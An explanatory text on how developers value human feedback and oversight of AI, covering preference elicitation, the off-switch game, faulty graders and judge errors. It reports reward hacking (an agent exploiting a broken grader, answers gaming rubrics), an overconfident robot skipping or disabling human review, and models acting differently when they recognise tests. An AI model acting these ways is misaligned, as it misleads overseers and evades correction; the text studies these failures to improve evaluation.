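- Does anyone still need some old records? There is a 10% chance that someone does. Deleting the records gains 2 if nobody needs them and loses 50 if somebody does. Keeping them gains nothing.

The answer about sorting is more uncertain. It carries 1 bit of information by Shannon's measure, compared with 0.47 bits for the answer about the records. But it is worth only 0.5, because a guess would be right half the time.

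Without an answer about the records, deleting them has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.2, so the agent should keep them. With an answer, it can safely delete them 90% of the time, for an expected gain of 1.8. The question about the records is therefore worth more than three times as much as the one about sorting.

The answer about the records would be worth less if it were more uncertain. If there were a 50% chance that someone needed them, the answer would be worth only 1.0. Its value peaks at 1.92 when the chance is about 4%, because deleting and keeping are then equally good.

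*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) calls this value the expected value of information of a question. It is calculated with the EVSI formula, using the person's answer in place of a study's result.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used this quantity to choose questions for pregnant women considering prenatal tests. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman feels about each outcome. The model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

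Their program started with a probability distribution over preferences, estimated from other women's answers. In each round, it found the best plan under the current distribution and estimated the woman's expected loss from following it. If that loss was small enough, it stopped. Otherwise it asked her the most valuable question and updated the distribution.

In tests on the recorded preferences of 51 women, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the age it assumed. The average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 (worst outcome) to 1 (best outcome). A stricter stopping rule required between 5.9 and 9.0 questions.

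People also make mistakes, which can change which question is more valuable to ask. If the customer with the database answers wrongly with probability *e*, the answer about sorting is worth 0.5 − *e*. The answer about the records is worth 1.8 − 6.8*e*, or zero if that is negative. Its value falls faster because a wrong deletion does so much harm. At a 10% error rate, it is still better to ask about the records (1.12 against 0.4), but at 25% it is better to ask about sorting (0.25 against 0.10).

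### Questions that are valuable only together

Choosing the most valuable single question can fail when no single answer would change the decision. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six outcomes arranged in a circle. A user values two neighbouring outcomes at about 0.95 each and the other four at about 0.05, but the program doesn't know which two. The program can either choose any neighbouring pair and get one of the two outcomes at random, or choose a safe alternative worth about 0.75.

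With no questions, the best gamble is worth 0.35. Suppose the program learns that one outcome is good. Its good neighbour could be on either side, so the best gamble is worth 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725, still less than the safe alternative. Each question on its own therefore has a value of zero, and a program that looks only one question ahead asks none.

If the answers are reliable, two or three well-chosen questions identify the pair and raise the expected value by 0.20, to 0.95. Each question subtracts 0.02 in the example, for an average total of about 0.05. Boutilier's program plans whole sequences of questions to find such gains. The method was at an early stage, and errors in its approximations sometimes made the program keep asking questions when it already had enough information to decide.

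The same problem arises with labels for training. One more label almost never changes which policy a developer releases, but a thousand might, so developers need to value labels in batches.

### Learning enough about the reward

In active reward learning, a program chooses which questions to ask people while it learns a reward model. One approach, used in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is to ask the questions expected to reveal the most about the true reward, but some facts about the reward don't affect what the policy should do.

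*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot has time for four moves, and only two routes could be best. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot doesn't need to know how much the person likes those two foods. It only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, which cuts the number of questions from four to two.

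Their method works as follows:

1. Start with a probability distribution over possible reward functions.
2. Draw several reward functions from it and find a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
3. Pick the two candidates whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
4. Ask the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about that difference.
5. Update the distribution with the answer, and repeat from step 3, refreshing the candidates from time to time.
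6. When the budget runs out, train the final policy on the average of the remaining reward functions.

In simulated driving and robotics tasks, this method did as well as earlier ones or better, with significantly fewer questions. But it doesn't quite maximise the value of information. If one policy is almost certainly better than another but the size of its lead is very uncertain, the method may choose questions about that size, even though the answers would hardly affect the choice of policy. Using only candidate policies that are best under some plausible reward makes this less likely.

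### Choosing comparisons for language models

Choosing which examples to label has been less successful in some recent work on language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In the online version, the current policy writes the answers during training. AI judges, including GPT-5 models, did the labelling in place of people.

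The researchers compared random selection with an active method that used the same number of labels. The active method first chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain. From these, it chose the pairs of answers that differed most in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. The active method took about 20 times as long per training cycle and gave little or no consistent improvement in how often a judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's.

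Active selection was useful mainly for preventing collapse. When Gemma-2B was trained to avoid harmful answers, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score barely changed. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for stronger models.

Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own answers are informative enough for a random sample to work well. Their experiment tested only one selection rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and that rule doesn't estimate how much a label will improve the policy. A pair with a large difference in implied reward may have a label that is easy to predict, in which case buying the label would do little to improve the policy.

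*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports better results for a method that chooses comparisons for training a reward model. The method consistently beat existing ones on the reward model's accuracy and on choosing the best of several answers. Active selection may therefore be more useful for training reward models than for training policies directly, but the two papers used different selection rules, which could instead explain the difference.

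### Letting a person stop the agent

People can also review an agent's plans before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent would gain from allowing such a review. The robot in the paper tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

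Let *U* be the plan's utility to the human, with 0 for switching off, and let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows the plan. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

Δ = E[π(*U*) *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

A perfectly rational human allows the robot's plan exactly when it is beneficial, so the robot can learn from the human's decision whether the plan is good. Waiting for that decision can't lower the expected utility, for the same reason that free information can't harm someone who uses it ideally.

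For example, suppose a robot's plan gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately has an expected value of 4. Waiting for a rational human to review the plan has an expected value of 8, because the human stops every bad plan. The review is therefore worth 4. If the robot were 99% sure that the plan was good, acting immediately would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so the review would be worth only 0.2. When reviewers' time is scarce, it should go to plans like the first.

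Human mistakes reduce the value of waiting. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e* in the first case, which is better than acting immediately when *e* is below one third. In the second case, an error rate of 2% cancels the benefit of waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

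They also analyse a human who errs mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*)

Here π′(*U*) is how quickly the chance of permission rises with the plan's utility, and P(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of decisions that follow the human's real interests. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random. More uncertainty about the plan, or a more discerning human, makes waiting more attractive.

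The robot makes this calculation with its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it is 99% sure that a plan is good when the true probability is 80%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting immediately is worth 9.7 and waiting for the human is worth 8.9, so it acts without review. The true values are 4 and 6.8, so waiting would have been better. An agent's incentive to accept a review is therefore weakest when it is overconfident, which is also when it most needs the review.

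Making the robot extremely uncertain isn't a good solution, because the robot would then choose plans badly. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Their model assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the plan. A robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

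*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related result by Milli and colleagues. When people make mistakes, an agent with a good model of their preferences can serve them better by acting on that model than by obeying every instruction. Requiring obedience can therefore reduce performance, but it protects against agents whose models are bad. How much performance to give up for that protection depends on how well the designers can tell agents with good models from agents with bad ones.

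### Demonstrations and comparisons

People can give training data as demonstrations, which a policy imitates, or as comparisons between answers. Comparisons can train a reward model, or DPO can use them to train the policy directly without a separate reward model. *Balancing the Budget* tested ways to split 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons. It used more than 1,000 training runs, covering summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and solving school maths problems.

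With fewer than 1,000 examples, collecting only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, a mixture did better, often with about three comparisons for every demonstration. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked as well as 20,000 with 75%.

Buying no demonstrations was a mistake, especially in maths. Without them, the model often gave a short answer with no working, and comparisons alone didn't teach it the required format. Spending the first part of the budget, less than 10%, on demonstrations improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%. The first few demonstrations were very valuable, but buying more soon became less useful than buying comparisons.

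The best split also depends on prices. *Balancing the Budget* gives the cost of using GPT-4o as $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. For human work, it cites estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. At most of the price ratios tested, it was better to buy comparisons than more demonstrations after some initial demonstrations.

These findings are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that a wide range of splits came within 10% of the best performance. Performance rises slowly with the amount of data, so a split that lowers performance by only a few per cent can waste a large part of the annotation budget.

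Wang and colleagues also propose a way to find a good split that uses little compute. A developer trains the smallest model in a family on five splits, from no demonstrations to only demonstrations, using the full number of examples planned for the large model. The developer then finds the range of splits that come within 5% of the best result and uses its midpoint for the large model. In tests on models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, this choice came within 5% of the larger model's best result 94.3% of the time. In those cases, finding the exact best split would have improved performance by at most about 5%, so a more detailed search is seldom worth much.

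This method has had little testing on tasks that differ from the training data. In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained and tested on matching tasks and used at most 15,000 examples. They warn that performance is less predictable when training data have to transfer to a new task.

### How much weaker labels achieve

Before paying for expert labels, developers need to know how much they would gain over cheaper ones. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model labels data for a stronger one, uses a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

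PGR = (student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

Each term is a score on the same test. If the supervisor scores 60%, and the student scores 70% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 80% when trained on correct labels, the PGR is 50%.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The weak model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. When GPT-4 learned language tasks from a GPT-2-level model's labels, it recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the training was changed to let it keep confident answers that contradicted the labels.

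The results were much worse for reward models, where students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap on the preference data used for ChatGPT. Weak labels were therefore a poor substitute for correct ones in training reward models, which is a reason to consider using expert time there.

PGR is a share, so it doesn't show how many points better labels would add. The gain from replacing weak labels with correct ones is:

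(1 − PGR) × (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

With the scores above, this is 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. If correct labels would raise the student to only 62%, the same PGR would leave 1 point to gain.

A high PGR also doesn't prove that the labels contained much information. The student may already have had the ability, as with the model that improved when Shao and colleagues gave it random rewards.

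### Explaining failures and preventing them

Reviewers can read the log of a failed task to find out what went wrong, or watch an agent at work and step in before it does damage. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether AI models that are good at diagnosing failures are also good at stepping in before damage is done. The agents under review worked in the back office of a simulated online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and recorded damaged stock.

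For the first job, a model received the complete log and the information that the agent had failed, then chose one action to replace. Five times, the researchers restored the shop to its state just before that action, inserted the replacement and let the original agent continue. They then subtracted the success rate from runs in which they put the agent's own action back, so the result excluded recoveries that would have happened anyway.

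For the second job, the model watched the same run without knowing how it would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, it could let the agent proceed or replace the action. It could intervene only once. These are the gains in success rate, in percentage points, on the same 62 failures:

| Model | Repairing the failure afterwards | Intervening during the run |
|---|---|---|
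| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best models at repairing failures but the weakest of five at preventing them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model that worked only on preventing failures, gained 43.5 points. A developer who chose a supervisor for its skill at explaining failures could therefore have chosen badly.

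GPT-6.1 Sol's timing may explain the difference. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as the one to change. In 81% of its interventions, it made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent then still had to make the crucial decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

For the other three models, the difference between the two scores could be due to chance. The tests used one simulated business, and 41 of the 62 failures came from the same agent. The results show that a model can be better at one of the two abilities than the other, but not how often this happens, and people might show a different pattern.

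After an irreversible action, diagnosing the failure mainly helps prevent later ones, so its value depends on how often the same fault would recur and whether the developer can correct it. Live supervision can prevent the damage in the current run, but it takes reviewers' time on every run, including those that would have succeeded.

Live supervision is less valuable when failures are rare. In the experiment, 62 of the 87 runs were heading for failure. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of the 25 successful runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2. These false alarms did no measurable harm, unlike the critic's interruptions on HotpotQA, but Canale and Soulis deducted 5 points for each intervention to account for the disruption.

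Suppose only 5% of runs were heading for failure, and each supervisor's gains and intervention rates stayed the same. If the only loss from false alarms were the 5 points, Gemini 3.8 Flash would add about 1.7 points per run, while GPT-6 Luna would subtract about 0.1. The test had so few successful runs that the false-alarm rates are imprecise, so a developer would need to measure them on many more ordinary runs before deciding whether to pay for live supervision.

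## When no perfect judge exists

Every gap measured so far depends on something that supplies the right answer, such as hidden tests, a simulator or an answer key. For a new task, developers first have to ask whether anything could supply it. Answers may be easy to check, the right answer may exist but take a lot of time or money to find, or people may disagree about what would make an answer right.

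### What a perfect reward model would be

We can check whether a program sorts a list correctly. A perfect reward model for this task would mark each candidate program correct exactly when it meets the specification, so the judge's substitution gap is well defined.

A long, informal proof of an open problem is also either sound or unsound, but experts may need months to determine which. A perfect reward model would give the verdict that a complete investigation would reach. *Viva La Vida* (2026), which studies AI agents searching for such proofs, describes judge errors that nobody can correct against a human reference. The system can also store a mistaken verdict, which then influences later attempts. Developers can often fully investigate only a few cases, so the measured gap is imprecise. If a perfect judge would rescue 10 of 100 sampled tasks, the margin of error is about 6 percentage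 points either way.

When people disagree, a "perfect" judge can mean several things, and no experiment can show which is right. Suppose that 60% of users want brief summaries, 40% want detailed ones, and an agent always writes brief ones. A reward model that perfectly predicts the majority's choice would leave the summaries unchanged, so the judge's gap is zero. One that perfectly predicts each user's choice would satisfy the other 40% too, so the gap is 40 points. If the minority cared three times as much as the majority, a reward model that maximised total satisfaction with a single style would choose detailed summaries for everyone.

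Researchers often make this choice implicitly when they decide which label counts as correct. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used sentence-comparison tasks that 100 people had labelled, and counted the majority's answer as correct. That is a reasonable convention, but when people split 51 to 49, a judge that picks the minority answer has not made the same kind of mistake as one that gets a sum wrong.

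### Oracles that failed in checkable tasks

Even when a task has a checkable answer, the program that checks it may be wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited the grader of τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers and change records in a database. To decide whether an agent succeeded, the grader resets the database, carries out the reference solution and compares the result with the database the agent left. It doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This doesn't affect the first score, but Chen's own software scored each session again after it ended, and so compared the reference solution with itself. As a result, an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check.

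Chen replayed 4,320 recorded sessions against a clean database, and the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The error also distorted comparisons between agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest original score, 98.0%, but its corrected score was 64.4%, almost 9 points below that of Qwen3.7-Plus. The corrected scores may still be too high, because the grader also accepts a required number that appears inside a longer one.

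To grade written answers, developers often have a language model write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question called for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. On one criterion, the rubric gave full credit for "0.0%" because there had been no prevention trials. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

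Across 150 questions, such answers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. But these figures depend on another model, the oracle, to judge whether an answer goes beyond the evidence. On 45 harder questions, Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed the oracle. The measured exploitation rate was 33% with one oracle, 67% with another and 76% with a third. All three used the same written standards, so even agreement between them would not have proved them right.

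A reference program can be broken too. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to reproduce a program for comparing software version numbers. The agent found that the original program reported success for every input, even when the comparison was false. It wrote a program that only reported success, and earned full reward because the output matched. Other graders rejected correct work. One required 0.664815 where the stated formula gives 0.664799, so an agent that calculated correctly earned nothing.

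An AI audit flagged faults in more than 60% of the collection's roughly 14,400 training environments. A second model rechecked 120 of them without access to the first model's verdicts. It reached the same verdict on 94 of the 105 flagged as faulty but only 6 of the 15 classed as sound, so the true share of faulty environments may be higher.

Careful human review reduces such faults but doesn't eliminate them. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified comes from the remainder, yet a year later researchers found that 26 of its 500 tasks still had tests that accepted wrong patches. Its hidden tests are a useful oracle for comparing judges, but errors in the tests could account for a gap of one or two points between judges.

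### How grader errors distort a gap

Random grader errors shrink a measured gap in the same way that they weaken a reward in training. If a grader accepts wrong answers with probability *f* and rejects right ones with probability *m*, and the true success rate is *J*, the measured rate is:

*f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*J*

Subtracting one measured rate from another cancels the first *f*, so the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − *m* − *f*. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With a grader that had these error rates, every measured gap would be about half the true gap.

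The bias can go the other way if the grader also acts as the oracle. Researchers often count a task as solvable if the grader accepts at least one candidate. In the earlier example, the agent has four candidates, each right with probability 0.3, and its judge chooses perfectly 40% of the time and at random otherwise. If *f* and *m* are both 0.1, the grader accepts a candidate with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and accepts at least one of the four with probability 1 − 0.66⁴ = 0.810.

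| What chooses and what is counted | Existing judge | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle chooses, true success | 0.484 | 0.760 | 0.276 |
| Perfect oracle chooses, faulty grader scores | 0.487 | 0.708 | 0.221 |
| Faulty grader chooses and scores | 0.487 | 0.810 | 0.323 |
| Faulty grader chooses, true success | 0.484 | 0.652 | 0.168 |

The same grader makes the gap look too small when it only scores the answers and too large when it also chooses them. In the second case, developers would measure a gain of 32 points, but submitting the chosen answers would gain them only 17. The overestimate grows with more candidates. With 32 candidates, the grader would almost always accept at least one, so measured success would be close to 100%, but only 79% of the chosen answers would be right.

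If a grader's error rates differ between policies, the measured success rate can rise even when the true rate does not. Suppose that an old and a new policy both succeed half the time, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 2% of the old policy's wrong answers and 30% of the new one's. The measured success rates would be 51% and 65%.

### Rare, severe harm

Average success can also be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose each successful task is worth $5, and a better judge would raise an agent's success rate from 80% to 84%, a gain of $0.20 per task. Suppose also that the agent deletes a customer's data in one task out of 10,000, at a cost of $20,000 each time. A safety check that prevented every such deletion would raise the success rate by at most 0.01 percentage points but save $2.00 per task, ten times the gain from the better judge.

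It is hard to know whether the rate is one in 10,000. If developers run 10,000 independent tests and see one deletion, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800. Across that interval, the safety check is worth between $0.05 and $11 per task, which is between a quarter of the better judge's value and 55 times its value.

Even if no test fails, the failure rate could still be high enough to matter. If the failure rate is *r*, the chance of *N* clean tests is (1 − *r*)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*N*. After 1,000 clean tests, the deletion rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would cost $60 per task. Showing that deletions cost less than $0.20 per task would take about 300,000 clean tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a similar limit for systems whose components are tested separately.

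Researchers have found ways to estimate rare failure rates with fewer tests. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which samples from a model altered to fail more often and then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model produces a harmful output with probability 0.1 and the original does so with probability one in a million, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of moving from each stage to a more severe one, then multiplies these chances. If 1 run in 100 reaches a worrying stage and 1 in 100 of those goes on to cause harm, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000, but each step only requires observing events that happen 1 time in 100.

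The importance-sampling method estimates the chance of failure for a given prompt, so developers still need to know which prompts the agent will receive. A person or an automated judge must also recognise the harm, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) acknowledges that its language-model judge is a potential source of error. When harm is rare, false alarms can make up most of the estimate, even with a good judge. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs and harm occurs in one run in 10,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real case.

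*PROBE* (2026) uses a language-model judge to audit whether agents follow company policies. Two of its authors labelled 208 cases by hand and disagreed about only one. For one policy classed as critical, they rejected every violation that the judge had reported. Checking every flagged case by hand would remove such false alarms, but would not find any harm that the judge missed.

### Stronger models and recognised tests

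A correct measurement may also become wrong when the policy changes. Stronger policies tend to make errors that are harder to catch, and their explanations may be part of the reason. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared how well seven models' justifications help people or judges tell right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the frontier models' justifications were about as useful as the smaller models' when the answer was right and the reader accepted it, but much less useful when the answer was wrong. A judge's gap measured on today's candidates may therefore understate the value of a better judge for next year's policy.

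Models can also recognise that they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Suppose that an agent takes a harmful action in 0.1% of tests but 1% of real tasks, and a critic would stop half of these actions. The test would show the critic reducing the rate of harmful actions by 0.05 percentage points, when the real reduction would be 0.5. An oracle could also reveal to the model that it is being tested, since real users don't supply perfect hints.

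The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another study, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But models may use what they know about tests without mentioning it, so searching their reasoning for mentions of testing can't rule out an effect on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high rate of recognition doesn't by itself show that a result is wrong.

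A model's awareness that it is being tested can make a result unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had remarked so frequently on being tested that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

### Mistakes that judge and policy share

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the policy. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then check the answers. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. Even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own than when it came from another model.

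So developers can't assume that a judge's error rate on one policy's answers holds for another's. If a judge accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, and its odds of accepting its own wrong answers are four times as high, it accepts 50% of its own. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore recommends testing a judge on errors made by the policy it will supervise.

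Shared errors can also hide a gap completely. Suppose developers have no answer key and use a stronger model as the oracle. If that model accepts the same wrong answers as the existing judge, replacing the judge with it changes nothing, and the judge appears to need no improvement.

Using a judge from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both accept one is:

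*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For example, suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation is 0.36, both accept the same 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. Using one method for reading a model's internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The rate of shared errors was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, the rate was slightly higher across families.

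Consulting more judges can make matters worse. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote will accept these answers almost every time, whereas a single judge would sometimes reject them. With many candidates, voting lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if it increases the number of wrong answers accepted by a larger factor than the number of right answers accepted. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

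Some judges make largely different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three frontier models and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. Some models were too strict and others too lenient. The overlap seems to depend on the task, so developers need to measure it on their own tasks.

A model can also usefully check its own work if it has something new to look at. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains that a checker can compare several attempts and look up any fact they disagree on. Jin and colleagues had the model identify one visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then examine the image for that detail without seeing either answer. The model accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than with the best existing method that did not depend on the proposed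 answer. Solving the problem again helped much less, because the model repeated its original error 79% of the time.

### Bounds instead of a single figure

When some verdicts are unknown, developers can report the success rate as a range. Chen describes a method by Gao and Zhou that classifies each of *N* recorded runs as a supported pass, a supported failure or unknown. With *P* passes and *U* unknowns, the success rate lies between *P*/*N* and (*P* + *U*)/*N*.

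The same idea gives a range for the gap between two success rates. Suppose that in 500 tasks the existing judge has 240 passes and 20 unknowns, and the oracle has 370 passes and 30 unknowns. Their success rates are 48% to 52% and 74% to 80%, so the gap is between 22 and 32 points. If every value in that range leads to the same decision, nobody needs to resolve the unknown cases. But the range accounts only for missing evidence, so the true gap may lie outside it if the grader gave wrong verdicts on other tasks.

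Some errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. The share of pairs for which two models both do this is therefore a minimum for how often they share errors. The method misses the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent, so a low minimum is not evidence that a judge is good.

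### Planted faults

Another way to test a grader is to give it cases with known answers. Zhang and colleagues gave coding graders a correct patch, an empty patch and a correct patch with one added line missing. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) accepts a new test only if a reference solution passes it and doing nothing fails it. A separate review still found invalid tests that had met both conditions. Such controls can catch a grader like the one in τ-bench, which could pass an agent that did nothing.

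Chen planted faults in the grader instead. Across the benchmark's retail and airline tasks and a third, artificial set of tasks, eight checks detected the planted fault in 54 of 57 cases. They missed a grader that hid its own internal errors, and they could not detect when numbers were matched too leniently. The 95% detection rate applies only to the kinds of faults Chen planted.

Planted faults are especially useful for rare harm. Developers can place 1,000 dangerous actions in recorded runs and measure how many a safety check stops, without waiting for an agent to attempt them. This measures how well the check works, but not how often the agent will attempt dangerous actions, so the expected loss remains uncertain. Artificial faults may also be easier to detect than a policy's own errors. Planting faults can't help when people disagree about which answers are wrong, because developers have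 to decide that before they can plant one.

### Expert panels

If the right answer is hard to find, a panel of experts can judge a sample. The panel can be wrong, so using it to choose answers measures the value of its advice rather than the value of perfect information. Separate experts should score the chosen answers, because having the same grader choose and score them introduces bias.

The number of panel members can be misleading. Kohli measured how strongly the errors of nine language models were correlated on each task. With *k* judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is:

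*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

On the main set of tasks, φ was 0.391, so nine models provided only 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar models, no matter how many, could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Human annotators were more independent, with 5.8 effective votes by the same measure.

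A panel of human experts can correct many of the errors that AI judges share, but not errors that the experts also make. If researchers report the split instead of only the majority's verdict, the panel can also show how far people disagree, but it can't decide whose view should count.

### Sensitivity analysis

Developers can also recalculate the result under different assumptions about the grader, the weight given to harm or the standard of success, to see whether the decision changes. In the comparison of two research projects, work on the judge had an expected gain of 0.092 and work on the policy 0.083. If grader errors inflated the first figure by more than about 11%, work on the policy would be better. In the example with a faulty grader, the measured gap was nearly twice the real gain, so developers would need to check the grader before choosing between these projects.

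The analysis would compare three possible values for the safety check, $0.05, $2 and $11 per task. If the check costs $0.02 per task, it is worth having in all three cases. If it costs $1, the decision depends on the failure rate, so better testing could be valuable.

Sensitivity analysis covers only the assumptions that someone thinks to vary, and it can't show which of them is true. Qin and colleagues learned that their results depended heavily on the oracle, but not which oracle was most accurate. People who disagree about what counts as success may not need to settle on a standard, because they can agree to fund a project that has the highest expected gain under every standard they consider reasonable. If the best project depends on the standard, they have to decide whose judgement counts before a larger experiment can help.
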